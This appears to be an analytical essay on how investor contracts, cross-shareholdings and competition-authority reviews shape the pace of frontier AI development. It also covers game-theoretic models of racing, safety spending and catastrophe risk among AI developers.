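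That calculation leaves out wages and all other costs, including the later TPU purchases. If Anthropic paid for those purchases evenly over the four years, $94–113 billion would fall due before the end of 2030, enough to exhaust the reserves even without the wages. Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for some months, but not to stop growing for years. It acknowledges in its prospectus that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

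Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company tries to limit this danger by planning its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are right, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower than planned.

New investors could also cover a shortfall. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But investors paid for that expansion while revenue was growing extremely fast. A developer that held back its best model for a year would be asking them for money after its sales had stalled, while its competitors' sales kept growing.

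### What the funding milestones reward

Investments that depend on milestones can make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose an investor in the example above has promised another $30 billion once yearly revenue passes $180 billion. The developer then has $75 billion if it releases and is still $20 billion short if it delays, so the difference in cash grows from $65 billion to $95 billion.

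The developer gives up shares for that $30 billion, so the money is not profit. If other investors would pay as much for the same shares, missing the milestone costs the developer very little. Missing it does the most harm when nobody else will invest, which is likely to be when sales are disappointing and the fixed bills are hardest to pay.

Google's milestones are based on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the payments linked to them. Access to the financing also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute contracts with other companies. Releasing a popular model sooner would help Anthropic reach the targets. However, Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past, and it had drawn none of the financing by the end of June, so the milestones have probably not forced it to hurry so far.

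Zinner says Anthropic meets Amazon's capacity milestones, while Cape Fear Advisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, says Amazon meets them by delivering compute. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, Anthropic gets its money when Amazon finishes data centres, and the timing has little to do with Anthropic's model releases. The payments still speed up development because they reward Anthropic for taking more machines.

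The milestones disclosed so far are based on revenue or capacity, and the one in Amazon's deal with OpenAI may depend on achieving AGI. None is known to depend on safety tests. An investor could require them, for example by releasing money only after outside evaluators had examined a model, but the developer would then have a financial reason to choose lenient evaluators.

### Companies that own shares in several rivals

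Several suppliers have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Owner | Investment in OpenAI | Investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | $5 billion promised in 2025, more at the listing |
| Amazon | $15 billion, with $35 billion more on conditions | 14.6% at the listing |
| Nvidia | $30 billion planned in February 2026 | $10 billion promised in 2025, more at the listing |
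| Google | None known | 13.4% at the listing |

Microsoft, Amazon and Google therefore gain something when a competitor does well, which may change how hard they compete.

The size of an investment can be a poor guide to how much the investor stands to lose. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in cash, far more than it has put into Anthropic, but it would lose much more if Anthropic failed than if OpenAI did. At a valuation of $850 billion, the $50 billion would buy only about 6% of OpenAI. Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with AWS over ten years.

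That valuation is uncertain. Most of it consists of notes that convert into shares. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded them at $130.5 billion on the same day.

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that many of the same sovereign wealth funds and institutions back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX.

### Limits on what the owners control

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting shares that Amazon and Google hold in the company generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, who can then vote shares that Amazon and Google could not.

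The contracts also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Nolan's figure of 15% for Google, from court documents, is the same cap rounded up. In April, $6.2 billion of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic did not convert into shares because the conversion would have taken Amazon past 12%.

But each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon held 14.6% at the listing, so it presumably waived its cap, unless the contract counts its shares differently. A cap that the investor can waive does little to protect the developer. It may exist mainly to keep the investor's stake below levels that would bring extra legal or accounting duties.

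Cape Fear Advisors points out that the prospectus also leaves Amazon and Google out of its sections on major shareholders and related parties, because their shares carry no votes. Together, the two companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

Even without votes, Google and Amazon keep some financial leverage over Anthropic. Google can defer its milestone payments. Amazon can choose to recover its older loans by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, which could reduce the cash Anthropic receives from Amazon when the loans fall due. Neither right lets the investor decide when Anthropic releases a model, but both could make a long delay harder to afford.

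## What competition authorities found in the partnerships

From late 2023, authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union examined whether merger law covered the partnerships, and whether they could shut other cloud companies and AI developers out of the market. The law's coverage was unclear because it deals mainly with companies that buy each other. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no voting rights, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI but never appointed a director.

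### When a partnership counts as a merger

Before the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can ask whether a deal harms competition, it has to show that the deal is a merger in the legal sense. The bar is fairly low. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a company can make a reviewable deal by gaining any of three levels of control over another, or by moving up from one level to the next:

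- Material influence is the ability to sway the other company's commercial policy, for example through a veto.
- De facto control is the ability to decide that policy without owning a majority of the votes.
- Legal control means owning a controlling interest.

The deal must also be large enough. In the two Anthropic cases below, either the target had to have UK sales of more than £70 million a year, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has four months to act, starting from the deal or from when it learned the important facts, whichever is later.

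When the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, it explained how a contract for computing power can create material influence by itself. If a developer depends heavily enough on one supplier, the supplier may be able to sway its decisions without owning any shares. According to Weil, another law firm, the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have this kind of influence over Mistral.

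Partnerships can harm competition even without a merger. A cloud company could keep its partner's models off other clouds, or refuse to supply scarce chips to developers it hasn't invested in. Ordinary antitrust law covers agreements with these effects, but an authority has to prove the effects case by case.

### What the American study found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership contracts and related internal documents. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff removed many names and blacked out whole passages to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company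 a finding concerns. The staff took no position on whether anyone had acted illegally.

Much of the investment came back to the investors in those years. Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic by March 2024, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google had invested about $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with it. One cloud company saw little risk in this circular spending at the time, writing that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself. By 2026, Amazon's investment covered only a small part of Anthropic's bill, so the circular spending that FTC staff described has become much less important.

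Some of the contract terms were new to the public. At least one developer could not release a model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions.

The documents also show how much the cloud companies hoped to learn from their partners. One described its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive. One planned to train its models on the output of its partner's. Another company called the employees partners placed in each other's teams "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. But executives at one cloud company agreed that they should not fund their own effort as well after investing in a developer. A partnership can therefore delay a new competitor or help to create one, and Microsoft's did both at different times.

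FTC staff listed several concerns about what the partnerships might do to competition, and the evidence for them varies.

Compute was in short supply. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. According to an internal document, "a few large customers" were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips at steep discounts. Staff worried that a cloud company might deliberately withhold capacity from its partner's rivals. The published documents don't show that any did, and a company that is short of chips will often favour its largest customers anyway.

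Staff asked whether a few companies would end up employing most of the people who can train frontier models. They pointed to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI and Amazon's with Adept. In each, the larger company hired the startup's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the startup. These deals are better evidence for the concern than the partnerships, which left OpenAI and Anthropic in charge of their own employees.

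Switching suppliers can take a long time. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after it signed with Microsoft. Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips has to replace them when it changes clouds. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have both added several large suppliers since the study. Developers of that size can evidently manage the difficulties, though a startup might not be able to.

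The concern about sensitive information has the most direct support. All three cloud companies sell their own models, and one saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. A cloud company wrote that its partnership gave it a "crystal ball" into what infrastructure AI would need in future years. Cloud companies that resell many developers' models can also see which ones are popular, and at least one used such data in its business decisions.

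Two of the FTC's commissioners objected to this list. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publishing the facts but told readers to skip the section on concerns or read it with "tremendous skepticism". It argued that nobody should draw broad conclusions from a quick study of three partnerships. That is fair, and staff had themselves written that they were not analysing the effect on competition. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman within days. Seven months later, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Troutman, still called the study's significance under the new administration uncertain.

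### The three British decisions

The CMA closed all three of its cases on the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships without ruling on whether they harmed competition.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Influence found | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No change of control |
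| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | No recent change of control |

The CMA closed the Amazon case on size alone. Its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) used Anthropic's UK sales for 2023, which were below the £70 million threshold. Anthropic would almost certainly exceed the threshold today, even though it rose to £100 million in January 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion a year, so only about 0.2% of its sales would need to be in the UK. But a new case would need a new change of control. If Amazon already gained material influence in 2023 or 2024, the four-month limit for challenging that change has probably passed.

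Amazon also obtained some protection against losing Anthropic to another buyer. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic had to notify Amazon of any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

The CMA did examine whether Google had influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. Google had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might have different interests. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly about technical matters. Anthropic's use of several suppliers helped to keep Google's partnership outside merger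 law.

That finding is two years old. Anthropic now owes Google more than it owes any other cloud partner, but it also has far more money and more suppliers than in 2024, so it isn't obvious that Google's influence has grown.

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

The Microsoft case was the most serious. The CMA opened it on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, because Microsoft had helped to bring him back. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, which Microsoft accepted, but by then it was too late to review the 2019 deal. The CMA had not thought the deal worth investigating in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft sent it a note about the $10 billion investment in February 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft's level of influence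 had probably not changed.

The CMA could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. It looked at three possible sources of that control.

On governance, the CMA found that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return. Microsoft learned of his dismissal less than an hour before OpenAI announced it. Its offer to hire OpenAI's employees put pressure on the board, but most of them had threatened to leave. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors, but the CMA judged that Microsoft's role was not decisive.

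The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's compute supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with companies on other clouds. The details are redacted.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also mattered. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, apparently without resistance from Microsoft.

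OpenAI's account changed during the case. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it. In September 2024, it described levers Microsoft held over five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of Microsoft using them. OpenAI had something to gain from the new account, since it wanted to restructure and argued that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. But the CMA also had both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

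The CMA decided that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not determine it. One important reason was that Microsoft had loosened its exclusive right to supply compute in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. Microsoft had business reasons for doing so, and no published evidence shows that it was trying to satisfy the CMA. There is stronger evidence that scrutiny influenced Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. According to a Reuters headline cited by FTC staff, it did so "to stave off antitrust scrutiny".

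TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' argument that the government's demands for economic growth may have shaped the decision. It also points out that the decision came a day after the formal inquiry began, though the CMA had by then been gathering evidence for nearly fifteen months. The word "clears" overstates the decision, because the CMA found only that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger and wrote that it had not found it free of competition concerns.

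### The European Union and later investigations

In January 2024, the European Commission announced that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger law. Material influence over a company is enough for a merger review in Britain, but not in the EU. In a speech that June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, but that the Commission was asking further questions about the exclusivity terms. OpenAI and Microsoft have since dropped most of those terms. In February 2024, France's competition authority opened an inquiry into generative AI that also covered the investments in Anthropic.

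*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating whether companies could monopolise key parts of the AI industry. In Britain, a regulator is examining Microsoft's business software because of concerns that customers find it too hard to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). That inquiry could affect how Microsoft sells AI to businesses, but it is separate from the OpenAI contract.

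### More rivals or a slower race

The authorities wanted more independent developers, each with access to compute and customers. The CMA feared that large companies would use partnerships to "quash competitive threats", but it saw a benefit in partnerships helping developers "bring their models to market faster". Ferguson wanted to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers, but warned that heavy regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad. People who think developers are already moving dangerously fast would consider some of these benefits harmful.

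Concerns about competition and concerns about race dynamics conflict most clearly over the ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI. A competition authority would normally dislike a contract that keeps one of the world's largest companies out of a market, while a person worried about race dynamics might welcome it for the same reason. The ban does not appear in the CMA's published decision, though it may be in one of the redacted passages.

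Competition authorities and people who want a slower race can agree on other terms of the partnerships. Limits on what a cloud company may learn from its partner would protect the developer from unfair competition and slow the spread of methods for building frontier models. People who want a slower race might also support the authorities' efforts to keep developers independent of their investors, if an independent board would be more willing to delay a release.

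The three CMA decisions, the concerns that FTC staff listed, and the commissioners' statements do not address the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested also studying whether the contracts might restrict free speech. The risk of catastrophe is absent partly because of the authorities' legal powers. The CMA was applying tests of control and size, and it did not reach even the question of harm to competition.

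A different part of the European Commission may be looking at the dangers of the AI models themselves. 北京日报's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), relaying American reports, says that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026. One of its offices had asked both companies about a series of AI models in October. The article's keywords include cyberattacks and loss of control, so the investigations would probably fall under the EU's AI Act, which regulates the models and not the companies' contracts with cloud partners.

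## What formal models say about rivals, resources and risk

The competition authorities treated extra developers as a benefit. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory to study how extra developers affect the risk of a catastrophe, and in most of their models the risk is higher with more developers. These models can help work out whether a contract raises or lowers the risk, and which assumptions that conclusion depends on. They can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on numbers that nobody knows.

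### Racing by skimping on safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

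A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), so

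disaster risk = 1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. Otherwise the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 33% for three. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because teams then win mainly through skill and gain less by cutting corners.

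The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, it is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. In the last case, the leading team can see how far ahead it is and takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader. On this view, Microsoft's return to the race would increase the risk both by adding a team and by narrowing the gap between the leaders.

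Both results have exceptions. When μ and e are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

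### A simpler model with shares in a rival

A simpler model, used here only for illustration, makes it easier to see what a stake in a competitor does. There are N developers. Developer i chooses a speed x_i, and X is the total of all the speeds. Developer i wins with probability x_i/X, everyone survives with probability 1 − kX, and k measures how dangerous speed is. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if everyone survives. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Developer i's expected payoff is then

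(1 − kX) × x_i/X = x_i/X − k·x_i

Going slightly faster raises the first term by (X − x_i)/X² and costs k. The developer stops speeding up when the two are equal. If all the developers are alike, each has a speed of X/N, which gives

risk = kX = (N − 1)/N

The risk is 50% with two developers, 67% with three and 75% with four. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the same numbers for uninformed teams when μ and e are both 1. With two developers, each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both went very slowly, each could expect almost 0.5, but then either could gain by speeding up.

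Now suppose that the first of two developers owns a share θ of the second and counts that share of the second's winnings as its own. When it speeds up, part of the prize it takes from its rival was already its own, so it gains only (1 − θ) times as much from taking the lead. The second developer's incentives are the same as before. Solving the two conditions together gives

risk = (1 − θ)/(2 − θ)

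If one developer owns 27% of the other (θ = 0.27), which was Microsoft's share of OpenAI in October 2025, the risk is about 42% instead of 50%. The owner cuts its speed by about 29%, while the other developer slows by only about 2%. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic would reduce the risk in a two-developer race to about 46%. Google's lack of voting rights makes no difference in this model, because the owner slows its own research and doesn't need control over Anthropic's.

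If one of N developers owns a share θ of another, the risk is (N − θ − 1)/(N − θ), the same as if a fraction θ of a developer had left the race. If Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, joined a race between OpenAI and one other company, the risk would rise from 50% to 63%. Without the stake, it would rise to 67%. In a race between six developers, the same stake would lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

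These percentages depend on strong assumptions. If the loser kept a fraction b of what the winner got, the risk would be (1 − b)(N − 1)/N, or only 25% for two developers when b is one half. A single developer has no reason to hurry in this model, so it faces almost no risk, but a real one would have impatient investors and perhaps foreign rivals. The model also assumes that nobody can spend money to make fast development safer.

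The result for shareholdings also assumes that the people who set the pace of research care about the value of the company's investments. Microsoft's shareholders might, but Suleyman's team is there to build competitive models. A company that owns shares in two developers but trains no frontier models has no research of its own to slow, so in this model its holdings matter only if it can influence the developers' decisions. Developers could also promise, before anyone knows who will win, to share their gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

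### When extra rivals make everyone more careful

In the model from Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by contrast, adding a second developer is dangerous, but each one after that makes the others more careful.

Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but there is an unknown point beyond which they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful developer. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. A parameter α describes how decisive a technical advantage is. If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, then in the safest equilibrium

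risk = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

Polborn plots an example with π = 0.1 and α = 30. The formula gives a risk of 42% for two developers, 39% for three, 32% for five and 21% for ten. With many rivals, a slightly stronger product is unlikely to decide who wins, so developers have less reason to take risks for one. Each developer's loss from a catastrophe is the same however many others it also kills.

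This result depends on two differences from the simpler model together. If only the fastest developer's speed mattered in the simpler model, the risk would still rise, from 33% with two developers to 40% with three. If total speed mattered but a catastrophe was ten times as bad as winning was good, the risk would be much lower but would still rise, from about 4.5% to 6.1%. So people who cite Polborn in favour of more competition have to believe both that the least careful developer determines the danger and that developers fear catastrophe much more than losing.

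The effect of a new developer also depends on how much it wants to win. In Polborn's equilibrium, every developer uses the same level of restriction, and whether that level is stable depends on the developer that most wants to win. If a third developer valued winning at 0.2 instead of 0.1, its arrival would raise the risk in the example from 42% to 56%. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible, because a developer that is careful on its own gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

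Polborn's argument suggests that me-too entry is fairly harmless, since a third developer changes the risk by less than three percentage points if it is no more eager to win than the others. Having only one developer would bring a much larger benefit, but no contract between two companies could have ensured that.

### What developers do with more resources

In a later model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

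There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from AGI overall, even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Above it, firms keep racing although they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a 2026 article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris, Dziuda explained why they don't stop: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out can still be destroyed in a catastrophe that another firm causes.

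Suppose winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −1. If a firm stays out of the race, there is a 40% chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −0.4. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 50%, but it has a 25% chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is −0.25. It will join, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that the United States and China undervalue the option to wait because each fears coming second.

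In this model, extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, one with more resources can spend more on both safety and speed, and the risk can fall. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. The difference probably comes from what the firms expect to gain. A firm that expects AGI to be worth having has a reason to protect it, while one that is racing only because the others are has more reason to spend extra money on getting there first.

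The effect of the cloud companies' investments is therefore uncertain. The extra computing power could have made OpenAI and Anthropic safer if the race has fewer competitors than the critical number, and more dangerous if it has more. Nobody knows which is the case, and the answer could change when a company like Microsoft joins. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A contract that funds one developer and keeps its investor out of the race does roughly that, although Microsoft and OpenAI did not intend it as such a policy.

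Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible promise to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. An extra developer can therefore reduce the danger if it puts safety first and its rivals believe it will keep doing so.

### How much faster rivals go than they would together

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the harm from racing. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slowly gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each later stage, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer.

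Two forces make developers go faster than they would if they acted together. Gan calls the first the hazard externality. If one of three developers speeds up, it bears only about a third of the extra danger, and its rivals bear the rest. The second is the contest, in which a developer that arrives earlier takes some of the commercial prize from its rivals. The developers as a group gain nothing from this, because somebody wins the prize whatever their speed.

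Gan measures the benefit of waiting by how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative danger. A racing developer accepts the month only if the reduction is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is now the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is 8.25% a month. Impatience contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under a common rule that limits every developer at once, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

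| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

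The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took, along with the number of developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose κ to make that the equilibrium. The model adds the comparison with other cases, such as the 69 months and 6% under a common rule. Gan describes all of these as numbers for a scenario and doesn't claim to estimate the risk from any real developer.

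The common rule in the table is also very strict. It would leave capability research with 0.06% of compute, which would almost stop the research at first, although it would still grow because compute doubles every six months in the model. Governments seem more likely to accept a rule that could add no more than a year, but that rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest also matters less, because removing it closes an average of 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the 75% case. The 65% is an average because the effect depends on the order of removal. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because a developer that ignores most of the danger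 it creates will take more risks for the same prize.

If the probability of a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%, the model cannot explain why developers would spend exactly half their compute on capability research, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make them spend more. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. The researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff, so their answers don't rule out Gan's scenario, but they are a reason not to treat 75% as the expert view.

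#### More developers and more safety spending

In Gan's model, adding a developer makes each of the others race harder, because each then bears a smaller share of the danger it causes and has one more rival to take the prize from. Going from two developers to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

That comparison assumes that each developer keeps its own compute, and that adding a developer doesn't in itself add danger if they all go at the same speed. Gan also tried a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual developers could then slow down as more joined, but the total risk still rose in every case from one developer to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms increase the risk, even though their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms.

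One developer slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to all of them. If one of the three slows its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Rivals could even speed up in response if the prize were small compared with what every surviving developer keeps. The old ban on Microsoft's AGI research restrained only one company, so its effect on the others would have been similarly limited.

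More safety research lowers the risk, but developers use some of the benefit to go faster. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4.1%.

#### Sharing every discovery

Gan finds that if all developers published their capability research at once, they would slow to the common rule's pace even without the rule. None could get ahead of the others, so the contest would disappear. Each discovery would also move all developers forward together, so a developer would have to weigh all the added danger against its own gain from arriving sooner.

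This result requires complete and immediate sharing. If developers published late or kept some of their work secret, they could still gain from a head start. Gan also notes that foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The licence between Microsoft and OpenAI involves far less sharing than the result requires. OpenAI had no matching access to Microsoft's technology, and Google and Anthropic had no access to either company's. The licence would have slightly reduced what OpenAI could gain from getting ahead of Microsoft, but not what it could gain from getting ahead of everyone else.

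### When rivals can slow down without a rule

In most of the models so far, developers choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. This lets the firms cooperate on pacing, which means slowing down so that safety work can keep up.

Each firm can go at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the danger tends to grow as the firm gets further above it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability grows, where α is larger than β.

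The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they cannot keep pacing together |
| Between the two limits | Either race or pace |
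| Above (1 − g)α | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The first limit is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing together. If the danger is below this limit, each firm would rather race. The second limit is what a firm loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is above this limit, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against such a rival. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

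Between the limits, both firms are better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Their beliefs about each other therefore matter as much as the danger. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster or firms are more patient. A developer that needs revenue quickly to pay for compute is likely to be less patient.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where each firm deploys its newest models after a fixed delay and keeps them hidden until then. A firm could then speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. Pacing fails at any delay if the danger is low, but can still work at any delay if the danger is high enough. In between, it works only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7.

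Armstrong and colleagues usually find that rivals are safer when they know less about each other, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams make one choice and cannot react to what they learn, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks away, so knowing more helps them trust each other. Real developers change their plans all the time, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's model more realistic on this point, at least where developers are trying to cooperate. If they aren't, better information about a close rival may still make them hurry.

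Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models, and its own employees inside OpenAI, would have helped it notice if OpenAI sped up. OpenAI could not watch Microsoft in the same way, and neither company could watch every other developer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to firms' internal research could help all firms notice sooner when a rival speeds up.

The model has only two firms, so it can't show what happens when another joins. It also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. The limits would be different if the firms could speed up that research by spending more, or slow it down by neglecting it.

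### When to release a model

A developer can also take risks by releasing a finished model too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and decide later. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. An unsafe product can cause great harm, and the firm that released it pays for only part of that harm.

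In a formal model of competition between two firms, each may release too early because it fears losing the market. Each may also wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, so that they release later than would be best for their joint profits. Late release is much less worrying for safety, although it can delay what everyone learns from real use.

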